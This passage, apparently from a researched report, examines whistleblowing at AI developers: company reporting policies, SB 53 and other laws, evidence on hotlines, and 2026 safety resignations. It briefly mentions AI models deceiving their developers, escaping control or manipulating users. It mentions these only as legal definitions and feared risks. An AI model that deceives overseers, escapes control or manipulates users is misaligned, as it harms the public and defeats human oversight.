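Two other changes may leave her worse off. In 2024 OpenAI listed any violation of its AI safety policies, intentional or not, as misconduct that staff should report. It also forbade staff from trying to identify anyone who had used the anonymous line. The main text of the 2026 version no longer contains that ban, though OpenAI states that it can't access the metadata that would reveal who sent a report. A manager could still question the few people who knew about the missing test, and an explicit ban would give them a reason to refuse to answer.

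AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 Raising Concerns Policy with lawyers and academics who specialise in whistleblowing, and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI judged in a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), that the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the changes AIWI caused.

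AIWI particularly welcomed the compliance team's larger role, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. But the deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct, so they would not help the evaluator if OpenAI treated her report as a safety concern.

Several of AIWI's criticisms still apply. OpenAI does not explain how far the compliance team is independent of its lawyers and executives, and an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal. AIWI also found that the policy does not commit to some requirements of California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report. It accepted that OpenAI might meet these requirements anyway, but staff would not know to expect this.

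### Do staff trust these channels?

AIWI, a whistleblowing charity, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI developers and concluded that many did not know about their company's channel or did not understand it. One person in its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable even to ask. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former employee told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had attended training on whistleblowing. These accounts come from AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*, which omits the number of people interviewed. Employees who talk to a whistleblowing charity may also be more worried than their colleagues.

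Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as AIWI cites them, suggest that the worry is reasonable. About 75% of people who won awards for their tips had first tried to report the problem inside their company, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. If the 75% held for all whistleblowers, the risk of retaliation for those who reported internally, compared with those who went straight to the regulator, would be

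(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3 times as high.

This estimate is very rough because award winners are unusually successful whistleblowers and the two percentages describe different groups of people. A company also can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, which explains part of the difference. The figures therefore show only that using an internal channel tells the employer something it might not otherwise know, not that these channels are badly run. AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally.

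Staff can also judge a channel by how the company treats its critics. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's latest dismissals showed the risks of letting AI companies supervise themselves. An evaluator deciding whether to report the missing test would probably give such cases more weight than a written promise.

### The campaign for published policies

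In July 2025 AIWI began asking AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, with support from more than 35 signatories, including former AI employees, legal experts and academics. It argues that these documents contain no trade secrets and that outsiders can point out weaknesses before an employee has to rely on them. The Anthropic employee who preferred the chat channel thought publication mattered less than whether staff treated the hotline as a real option, and said that staff at Anthropic did. The employee also noted that reviewing internal documents for release takes time. But people outside OpenAI could notice that it had narrowed its definition of misconduct only because its policy was public.

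Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI contacted it and ran a campaign asking its employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Koch said he had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. He declined to name it because he was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter without naming the company. Without the company's account, outsiders can't tell whether it had a legitimate objection to how AIWI approached its staff.

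Anthropic published its policy that December. AIWI credited it for doing so without a scandal or pressure from regulators, unlike OpenAI, which had published its own after the row over its exit agreements. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs.

In June 2026, AIWI's comparison of six developers still listed only OpenAI as having made its policy public. It listed Anthropic as not having done so, perhaps because Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of the RSP, or because AIWI had not updated the entry. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had said they had policies but had not published them in full.

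None of the six published the number of reports it received or their outcomes. Anthropic had informally given METR some information about how staff used its channel, and it has committed to internal and external reviews of compliance with its reporting policy. Such statistics are fairly common elsewhere. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published figures on whistleblowing cases.

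### What the companies said about themselves

In late 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about their internal channels for raising concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered the questions on whistleblowing, but the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to. The published answers do not cover Meta or Mistral.

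All four companies said that the people handling reports could investigate senior managers without management's approval and hire outside experts. Anthropic's statement seems hard to reconcile with the reporting policy it published soon afterwards, which sent reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to the senior executive responsible for carrying out the RSP. Anthropic may have been describing its wider procedures, which remain unpublished.

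The institute also listed five kinds of concern and asked which ones each policy explicitly covered. Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected all five. OpenAI selected all except misleading statements about what its AI can do. xAI selected only violations of law, so an evaluator there could not be sure the policy covered concerns about a skipped test unless skipping it was illegal.

Some answers made the companies' policies sound better than they were. OpenAI claimed to protect external disclosure "broadly" in answer to a question that gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples. But the policy sentence it quoted in support was about government agencies, so an employee who went to a journalist could not rely on it. Google DeepMind said its policy was public and provided a link to Google's code of conduct, but AIWI did not accept the code as a published whistleblowing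 policy.

Only three companies' answers appear for the question about deadlines, and two of those companies had set no deadlines. The third said that if it missed a deadline, employees could take their concern to its leaders or board, and to regulators. This would help the evaluator more than most of the other protections because, with ten days left before a launch, a slow investigation is almost as bad for her as a refusal to investigate.

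### Do hotlines reduce wrongdoing?

With no figures from AI developers, the best evidence comes from other industries. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, analyses nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which also supplies the software for Anthropic's hotline. The paper compares how heavily staff used each company's system with the fines and lawsuits the company later faced.

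Companies that received more reports through their internal hotlines tended to have fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and to pay less in them. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over the next three years. This suggests that heavy hotline use is often a good sign, even though a company with more misconduct should have more of it to report.

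Stubben and Welch observed the companies and did not randomly give some of them better systems, so their study does not show that hotlines prevent wrongdoing. A culture in which managers listen to staff could lead to both more reports and fewer broken rules. Fewer fines could also mean that companies learned about problems early enough to keep them from regulators, even if they did not fix them all.

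A survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, another supplier of whistleblowing software, suggests the same. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said they had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. These are the companies' own estimates, and EQS benefits if people believe them.

Fines, lawsuits and financial losses are also poor measures of the danger that worries an AI evaluator. If her company skips a test and the model turns out to be harmless, no lawsuit follows, and the company's record looks the same as if it had run the test. A developer could therefore ignore evaluators' reports of skipped tests for years without being fined.

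The number of reports made at AI developers would be as ambiguous as the number of hotline calls that some compliance officers counted. AIWI also asks companies to publish how many of the people who made reports have since left. The evaluator would learn more from that figure about what might happen to her.

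## What does the law protect when an AI employee reports a danger?

In the United States, the law mostly protects employees who tell a superior or a government agency that their company has broken a law. California and a few other states also protect some warnings about dangers that don't break any law. American employees who take a concern to a journalist or an outside researcher usually aren't protected, though European and British law sometimes protects employees who do this.

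### Dangers that break no law

Before 2026, an AI developer in California could usually drop a voluntary safety commitment without breaking any law. If the evaluator from the earlier sections had told the state's attorney general in 2024 that her company was launching a model above its own threshold, she would have been reporting a broken promise. Her lawyer could have argued that the company had deceived its customers, which consumer law forbids, but her job would then have depended on a court accepting that argument.

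In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet". Koch's group, AIWI, has a stake in this claim because it campaigns for a new federal law, but California's general whistleblower statute does have this gap.

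That statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a law or regulation has been broken and reports it to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. She need not be right, and her report is protected even if making it is part of her job, as it is for people employed to find problems. She may also refuse to take part in something that would break the law. CSUDH, a public university in California, lists unsafe working conditions as another protected subject in a notice to its staff, but that protection concerns the safety of employees, so it would not cover a model that is dangerous only to the public.

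### Whom SB 53 covers, and for which dangers

SB 53 partly closes the gap. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, have extra duties. The law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) gives special protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a catastrophe caused by a model, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

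The evaluator clearly qualifies, and so do most alignment and security researchers. A product engineer who knows that the company released a filter unfinished might qualify, if building filters counts as addressing such risks. A salesperson who sees an email about a skipped test does not. Contractors don't qualify either, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Employees outside the definition can still use section 1102.5 to report a breach of SB 53, but not a danger that is legal.

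One of the two things a covered employee may report is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Help does not count if it consists of information available elsewhere in much the same form.

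This definition fits the evaluator's result fairly well, because her model gave a novice real help with a biological weapon. Her company could reply that help with one step isn't expert-level, or that a textbook contains the same advice. But she needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she could lose that argument and still have legal protection. This part of SB 53 would not protect her for reporting that a chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, because even hundreds of deaths would be separate incidents.

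### When breaking a framework breaks the law

A covered employee may also report a breach of SB 53's rules for developers. One of those rules requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking the framework breaks state law. She may report this even if the model turns out to be harmless. She can now point to a missing test without having to prove that anyone was in danger, an option she lacked in 2024.

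The rule applies only to the framework the company publishes under the statute, which at Anthropic is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Skipping the test would not by itself violate SB 53 if only the Responsible Scaling Policy required it.

The evaluator might still have a case if the company misdescribed what it had done. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. A published report that implied the company had tested the new model could break this rule. The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and her manager may sincerely believe that the old results still apply. Even if that exception protects the company from a penalty, the evaluator could still be protected, because her protection depends on what she reasonably believed.

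Developers also decide how demanding their frameworks are. The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as thresholds and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A promise to run "appropriate" tests is harder to prove broken than a promise to run named tests, so the law may encourage vague promises.

A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If executives raised a threshold ten days before a launch, staff might not be able to read the reasons until 20 days after the launch. An evaluator could argue that the old threshold applied until the company published the change, but the statute does not settle this.

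The penalty for breaking a framework is at most $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest of the large developers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A determined company could treat the penalty as a cost of launching on time, although it would probably fear the bad publicity more.

### Telling someone under SB 53

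SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send it incident reports and members of the public may also do so. If the evaluator reported a breach of the law to that office, she could rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to government agencies in general. She might have no protection for reporting a legal danger there, so the attorney general is the safer choice.

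The list doesn't name the board, but a court would probably treat a report to directors as protected, because they ultimately have authority over everyone at a company. An employee who wrote to every director, as Ed Pierson did at Boeing, would still take a small legal risk that she could avoid by also telling her manager.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. Each month, they must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going and what they have done in response. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the clause does not forbid it. The statute does not specify who must investigate, so Anthropic's choice of the Responsible Scaling Officer seems compatible with it, provided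 that a court considers the process reasonable.

### Proving retaliation

An employer that punishes someone for a report will rarely admit it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and warning about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because harm to children using a chatbot is not among the catastrophic risks it covers. Section 1102.5 would help only if she had reasonable cause to think the launch broke a law.

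SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. The employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, even if it was not the only reason. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

She can also ask for a court order while the case continues. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, and must consider whether refusing would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. This could help her more than a large award years later. Sanford Wadler, for example, won millions from Bio-Rad but never got his job back. The company could still discipline her for something unrelated to her report.

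SB 53 also requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised account of employees' reports every year from January 2027, so outsiders should get some figures even if the developers still publish none.

### New York, Illinois and Britain

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act protected employees, but the version that legislators passed in June 2025 did not. The act's rules for developers take effect on 1 January 2027. Staff in New York can instead use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

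An evaluator in New York could therefore report a danger even if it broke no law, and she would not have to show that it might kill more than 50 people. Before going to a public body, she would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer. She could skip that step in some cases, such as when the danger was imminent and serious.

Illinois has its own law on frontier models, SB 315, but staff there do not have to depend on it either, because the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety since January 2025. The Act protects reports to government agencies and supervisors, and it explicitly includes board members, whose status is unclear in California. In this respect, a safety researcher in Chicago may have broader protection than one in San Francisco, where most of the leading developers have their staff.

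Utah considered a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House objected to the whole bill, which would also have required safety plans and incident reports, so its opposition doesn't show what it thought of the whistleblower protections.

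Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where employees have had legal protection for reporting dangers since 1999. Even if no one has broken a law, British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that she is revealing a likely danger to someone's health or safety and that the disclosure is in the public interest. She may tell her employer or one of a list of official recipients, which includes members of Parliament. In some circumstances, such as when her employer has ignored the same warning, the law also protects her if she goes to the press, provided she acts reasonably and not for personal gain.

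### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Before then, it could protect AI staff only if they reported a breach of other EU law that the directive covered, such as product safety or data protection rules.

The Directive protects contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and concerns a breach. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. An evaluator who believed her company had designed a test so that the model would pass might therefore be protected, even if the company had run every test on its list.

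An employee may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language and lets people exchange messages with officials anonymously. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. That response could come too late for an employee worried about a launch in ten days, but she can contact the AI Office without waiting for it.

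The Directive also protects some public disclosures. An employee may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time. She may do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that the authority would not deal with it, or that she would face retaliation for reporting to the authority. A private conversation with an outside researcher is less clearly protected, because the researcher is not an authority and the conversation doesn't make anything public.

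If an employee is penalised after making a report, the law presumes that the report was the reason, and the employer must prove otherwise. Each EU member state writes these rules into its own law, and they mainly help people employed in Europe. An evaluator in San Francisco could report through the AI Office's tool, but a Californian court would probably apply American law to a dispute over her dismissal.

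### Securities law

American securities law protects employees who report fraud on investors, so it covers a safety concern only if the company has misled investors about it. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a secrecy agreement. The OpenAI whistleblowers who complained in 2024 about the company's exit agreements relied on this kind of protection.

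The SEC can enforce the rule without showing that anyone stayed silent. In the first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped from coming forward. In 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over its agreements with staff. The SEC has also fined an unlisted company, so being unlisted doesn't exempt OpenAI from the rule.

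Employees of listed companies have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers reports of suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed. The company has given investors its assessment of its models' abilities and risks, so an employee who believed one of those statements was materially false could report it as possible fraud. If the company had described the danger honestly and launched the model anyway, she would probably have no violation of securities law to report.

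### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would cover reports of breaches of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and a company's failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to the public (U.S. Senate, 2025). Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths.

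The most detailed assessment comes from supporters of the bill. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI, praises the bill for covering former employees and contractors and for preventing companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Under the bill, employees could report to a superior, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress. Those who proved retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

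AIWI objects mainly to the words "appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company had dealt with it badly, and the company could call almost any response appropriate. The wording has some merit, because a developer that finds a danger in testing and fixes it has done what the public wants. But an evaluator often has to report before she knows what her company will do, so the wording could leave her unsure whether she is protected.

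Outside evaluators such as METR often test models under an agreement with a developer but do not work for it, so the bill would probably not protect them if the developer retaliated. The bill also would not cover reports that a company had broken a state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections.

AIWI also thinks it is uncertain whether back pay would include unvested shares. Suppose the evaluator earned $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 a year in vesting shares, and won her case after two years. Double back pay would be $1.2 million without the shares and $4 million with them. An employee on a work visa can also lose the right to stay in the country if she is dismissed, and the bill does not address immigration status.

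Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

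Congress could also weaken California's law. The discussion draft of the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) included a section against retaliation, but it was later split into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. The office of one of the bill's sponsors told Saxena, for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

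Such a law could hurt employees even if it left SB 53's protections for them intact. Those protections cover reports that a developer has breached SB 53's rules, so employees would lose that ground for reporting if Congress cancelled the rules. They could still report a catastrophic danger, but not a missing test on a model that might be harmless. The outcome is uncertain. In November the same sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, circulated an explanation of the bill that would let more protective state laws stand.

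### Who may hear the concern

The answers below assume that the employee meets each law's other conditions, such as having a reasonable belief:

| Law | Can she report a danger that is legal? | Telling the board | Telling a regulator | Telling an outside researcher or journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No | Probably protected | Protected | Not protected |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic | Probably protected | Attorney general and federal authorities | Not protected |
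| New York, section 740 | Yes | Probably protected | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Not protected |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Britain | Yes | Protected | Listed recipients | Sometimes, if reasonable |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if it defeats the purpose of a covered rule | Protected through the internal channel | Protected | Public disclosure sometimes; a private talk with a researcher is doubtful |
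| US securities law | No | Probably protected at listed companies | SEC | Not protected |
| Federal AI bill (not in force) | Yes, if the company responds badly | Probably protected | Protected, as is telling Congress | Not protected |

### Trade secrets and security

Companies have a serious reason to oppose wider disclosure, and they see secrecy clauses as partly a safety measure. A test report on how a model helped with a weapon may contain the dangerous steps, and a description of weak security would help a thief. Much of the other information an employee might disclose is commercially valuable, and an employee who leaves for a rival could claim that copied documents are evidence of a safety problem.

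American legislators have mostly restricted who may receive a report, while leaving employees free to include sensitive details. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other agencies, and must leave material that poses those risks out of the annual account. A 2016 federal statute gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. The immunity provision does not mention dangers that break no law, so an evaluator who wanted to report one would need legal advice about what to hand over.

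Poor security can also be a reason to protect employees who speak up. Staff may be the first to notice that someone could steal a model's weights, and a company that silences them makes theft easier. The federal bill covers such reports.

The companies' argument is much stronger against disclosure to the public, because nobody can make a journalist or a website keep a dangerous method secret. AIWI wants the federal bill to protect public disclosure when official reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. An employee could often give such a warning without technical details, by saying that her company had skipped a required test without describing the test. The EU's rules encourage this restraint, because they excuse an employee for disclosing confidential information only if she had reasonable grounds to think it necessary to reveal the breach.

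### Does protection make people speak?

The best-known evidence on what happens to whistleblowers comes from cases of accounting and other corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

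In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person alleged that the company had responded by dismissing them, pressuring them to resign or significantly changing their responsibilities. These are the employees' own claims, from a few dozen cases at most. The sample also leaves out anyone whose manager quietly fixed the problem, so the risk for a typical employee who raises a concern is probably lower. But an evaluator considering an external disclosure still has good reason to expect retaliation.

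Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened employees' legal protection in 2002, but their share of the frauds exposed did not rise afterwards. Dyck and colleagues suggested that keeping a job is a small reward for someone whose coworkers shun her, and no reward if the fraud bankrupts the company. The comparison is crude because only two years of the sample followed the reform and many other things changed in that time.

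Early decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley may also have discouraged people from reporting. Two senators who had written its whistleblower provision complained that the Labor Department read it too narrowly. Gitau and colleagues relate the senators' claim that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee could cause similar disputes, and an engineer might learn only in court that her work on filters did not qualify her for protection.

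Money seems to have had a larger effect. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money the government recovers. This is most useful in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample, compared with 14% of frauds in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare differs from other industries in many ways.

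Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers whistleblowers a reward. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million, but only for breaches of securities law. Rewards could attract weak or opportunistic claims, though Dyck and colleagues found no higher rate of dismissed lawsuits in healthcare, where rewards are available. A reward would also give the evaluator a conflict of interest, since she would gain if her employer had broken the law.

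Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos provide better evidence that the cost of retaliation matters in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (2021). They used changes in unemployment insurance, which American states set at different levels and raise at different times. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly but do not change how safe a workplace is. They found that when benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the federal safety regulator. States may raise benefits because of local economic conditions that could also affect complaints, but this design comes closer to isolating the effect of fear of dismissal than comparing people who spoke up with people who did not.

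The result suggests that making retaliation less costly leads some people to speak up, and a law that reliably restored lost pay might do the same. The size of the effect at an AI developer is harder to judge. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700 in all, which is less than 1% of the $1.7 million in equity that the evaluator in the earlier example stood to lose. For someone in her position, the rules on unvested shares and quick court orders probably matter much more.

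## What have employees achieved by resigning or protesting in public?

Employees' public protests have helped change contracts, company policies and laws, and in 2026 they drew a great deal of attention to the dangers of AI. Nobody has shown that a resignation or an open letter stopped an AI developer from launching a model. The clearest concession to protesting staff was Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, which Google dropped less than seven years later.

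### How leaving and complaining affect each other

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman calls leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining about it "voice". The possibility of exit can strengthen voice. A manager has more reason to listen to the evaluator from the earlier sections if she could find another job next week and her team would struggle without her. Loyalty delays her departure, which gives the manager time to respond.

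Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in the letter that preceded Sam Altman's return in November 2023. No protest about safety has drawn close to that share of a company's staff.

When people leave an organization, protest inside it can also weaken. Hirschman gives the example of a declining state school, where the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, leaving behind the parents least likely to complain. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one critic's estimate, and it doesn't show whether the people who left had been the most outspoken.

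Other senior people left OpenAI in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team; Josh Achiam, the chief futurist; and Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*). They may not have left in protest, but an evaluator who wanted a senior ally would have fewer people to ask.

Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. Some officials in President Johnson's administration doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign, and their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Their objections were predictable, so colleagues could easily discount them and still feel that they had heard both sides. An evaluator who objects before every launch could be discounted in the same way.

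### Why people resigned

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and promised to do it.

Later that month OpenAI announced a board committee on safety and security. Leike's criticism may have contributed, but the company was also dealing with the row over its exit agreements. Leike had asked the colleagues he left behind to change the company's culture, telling them "I am counting on you" (Fortune, 2024). He went to Anthropic to do similar work, so OpenAI lost an experienced critic to a rival.

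Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter to colleagues, which said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) adds that he described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". According to *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026), the peril he warned of came from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Sharma did not name a decision he opposed or a commitment the company had broken, so Anthropic had nothing specific to answer or put right. Fifteen days later, its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, which no longer included the general promise to pause.

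Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, made a much narrower complaint in The New York Times. She had "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. OpenAI had promised that adverts would not influence the chatbot's answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), she worried that advertising would give the company incentives to override its own rules. Outsiders can check a prediction like that over time, which they can't do with Sharma's letter. Entrepreneur reported no reply from either company, and there is no public sign that either resignation changed what the companies did.

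Press reports of an "exodus" can make protest look more common than it is. Entrepreneur, for example, grouped Sharma and Hitzig with two co-founders of xAI who left within a day of each other. But the co-founders posted friendly farewells, according to Tech Brew, and Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached far more people. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged researchers at both companies to demand different conditions.

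*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development.

Two senior colleagues who had not resigned backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Nolan reported no reply to Coxon from either company.

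Coxon said much the same as employees who had resigned earlier, but many more people listened. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes this to timing. Earlier warnings had mostly stayed within the AI community. By September the public had heard about the attack on Hugging Face and an AI breakthrough in mathematics, and was ready to believe that the technology was powerful. If Lambert is right, the next person to resign may not get as much attention.

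David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic that October, he criticized the company's culture more than particular rules. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he mainly objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power, where a single failed part or human error should not cause a disaster.

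A former OpenAI safety employee thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. But OpenAI was moving so fast that he considered this nearly impossible, so he decided to work on the problem from outside.

OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. Days earlier, the press had reported an example, saying that the company was shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson could still be right about the culture, because a company can hold back a model that fails a test and yet learn about other dangers only when something goes wrong.

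Some readers questioned his motives. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, quotes a proposal that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. This is a fair request because disclosure would show readers what the person stood to gain or lose, though not whether the criticism was correct.

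Shaya Zarkesh, who led a team that built tools for Anthropic's researchers, left the company at about the same time as Coxon. Three months later, he explained himself in an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), in which he criticizes how altruistic people reason. He argues that if they believe their company will do more good than its rivals, they have a moral argument for keeping it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He adds that they have a reason to think badly of rivals, because their own work is harder to defend if the rivals are careful too.

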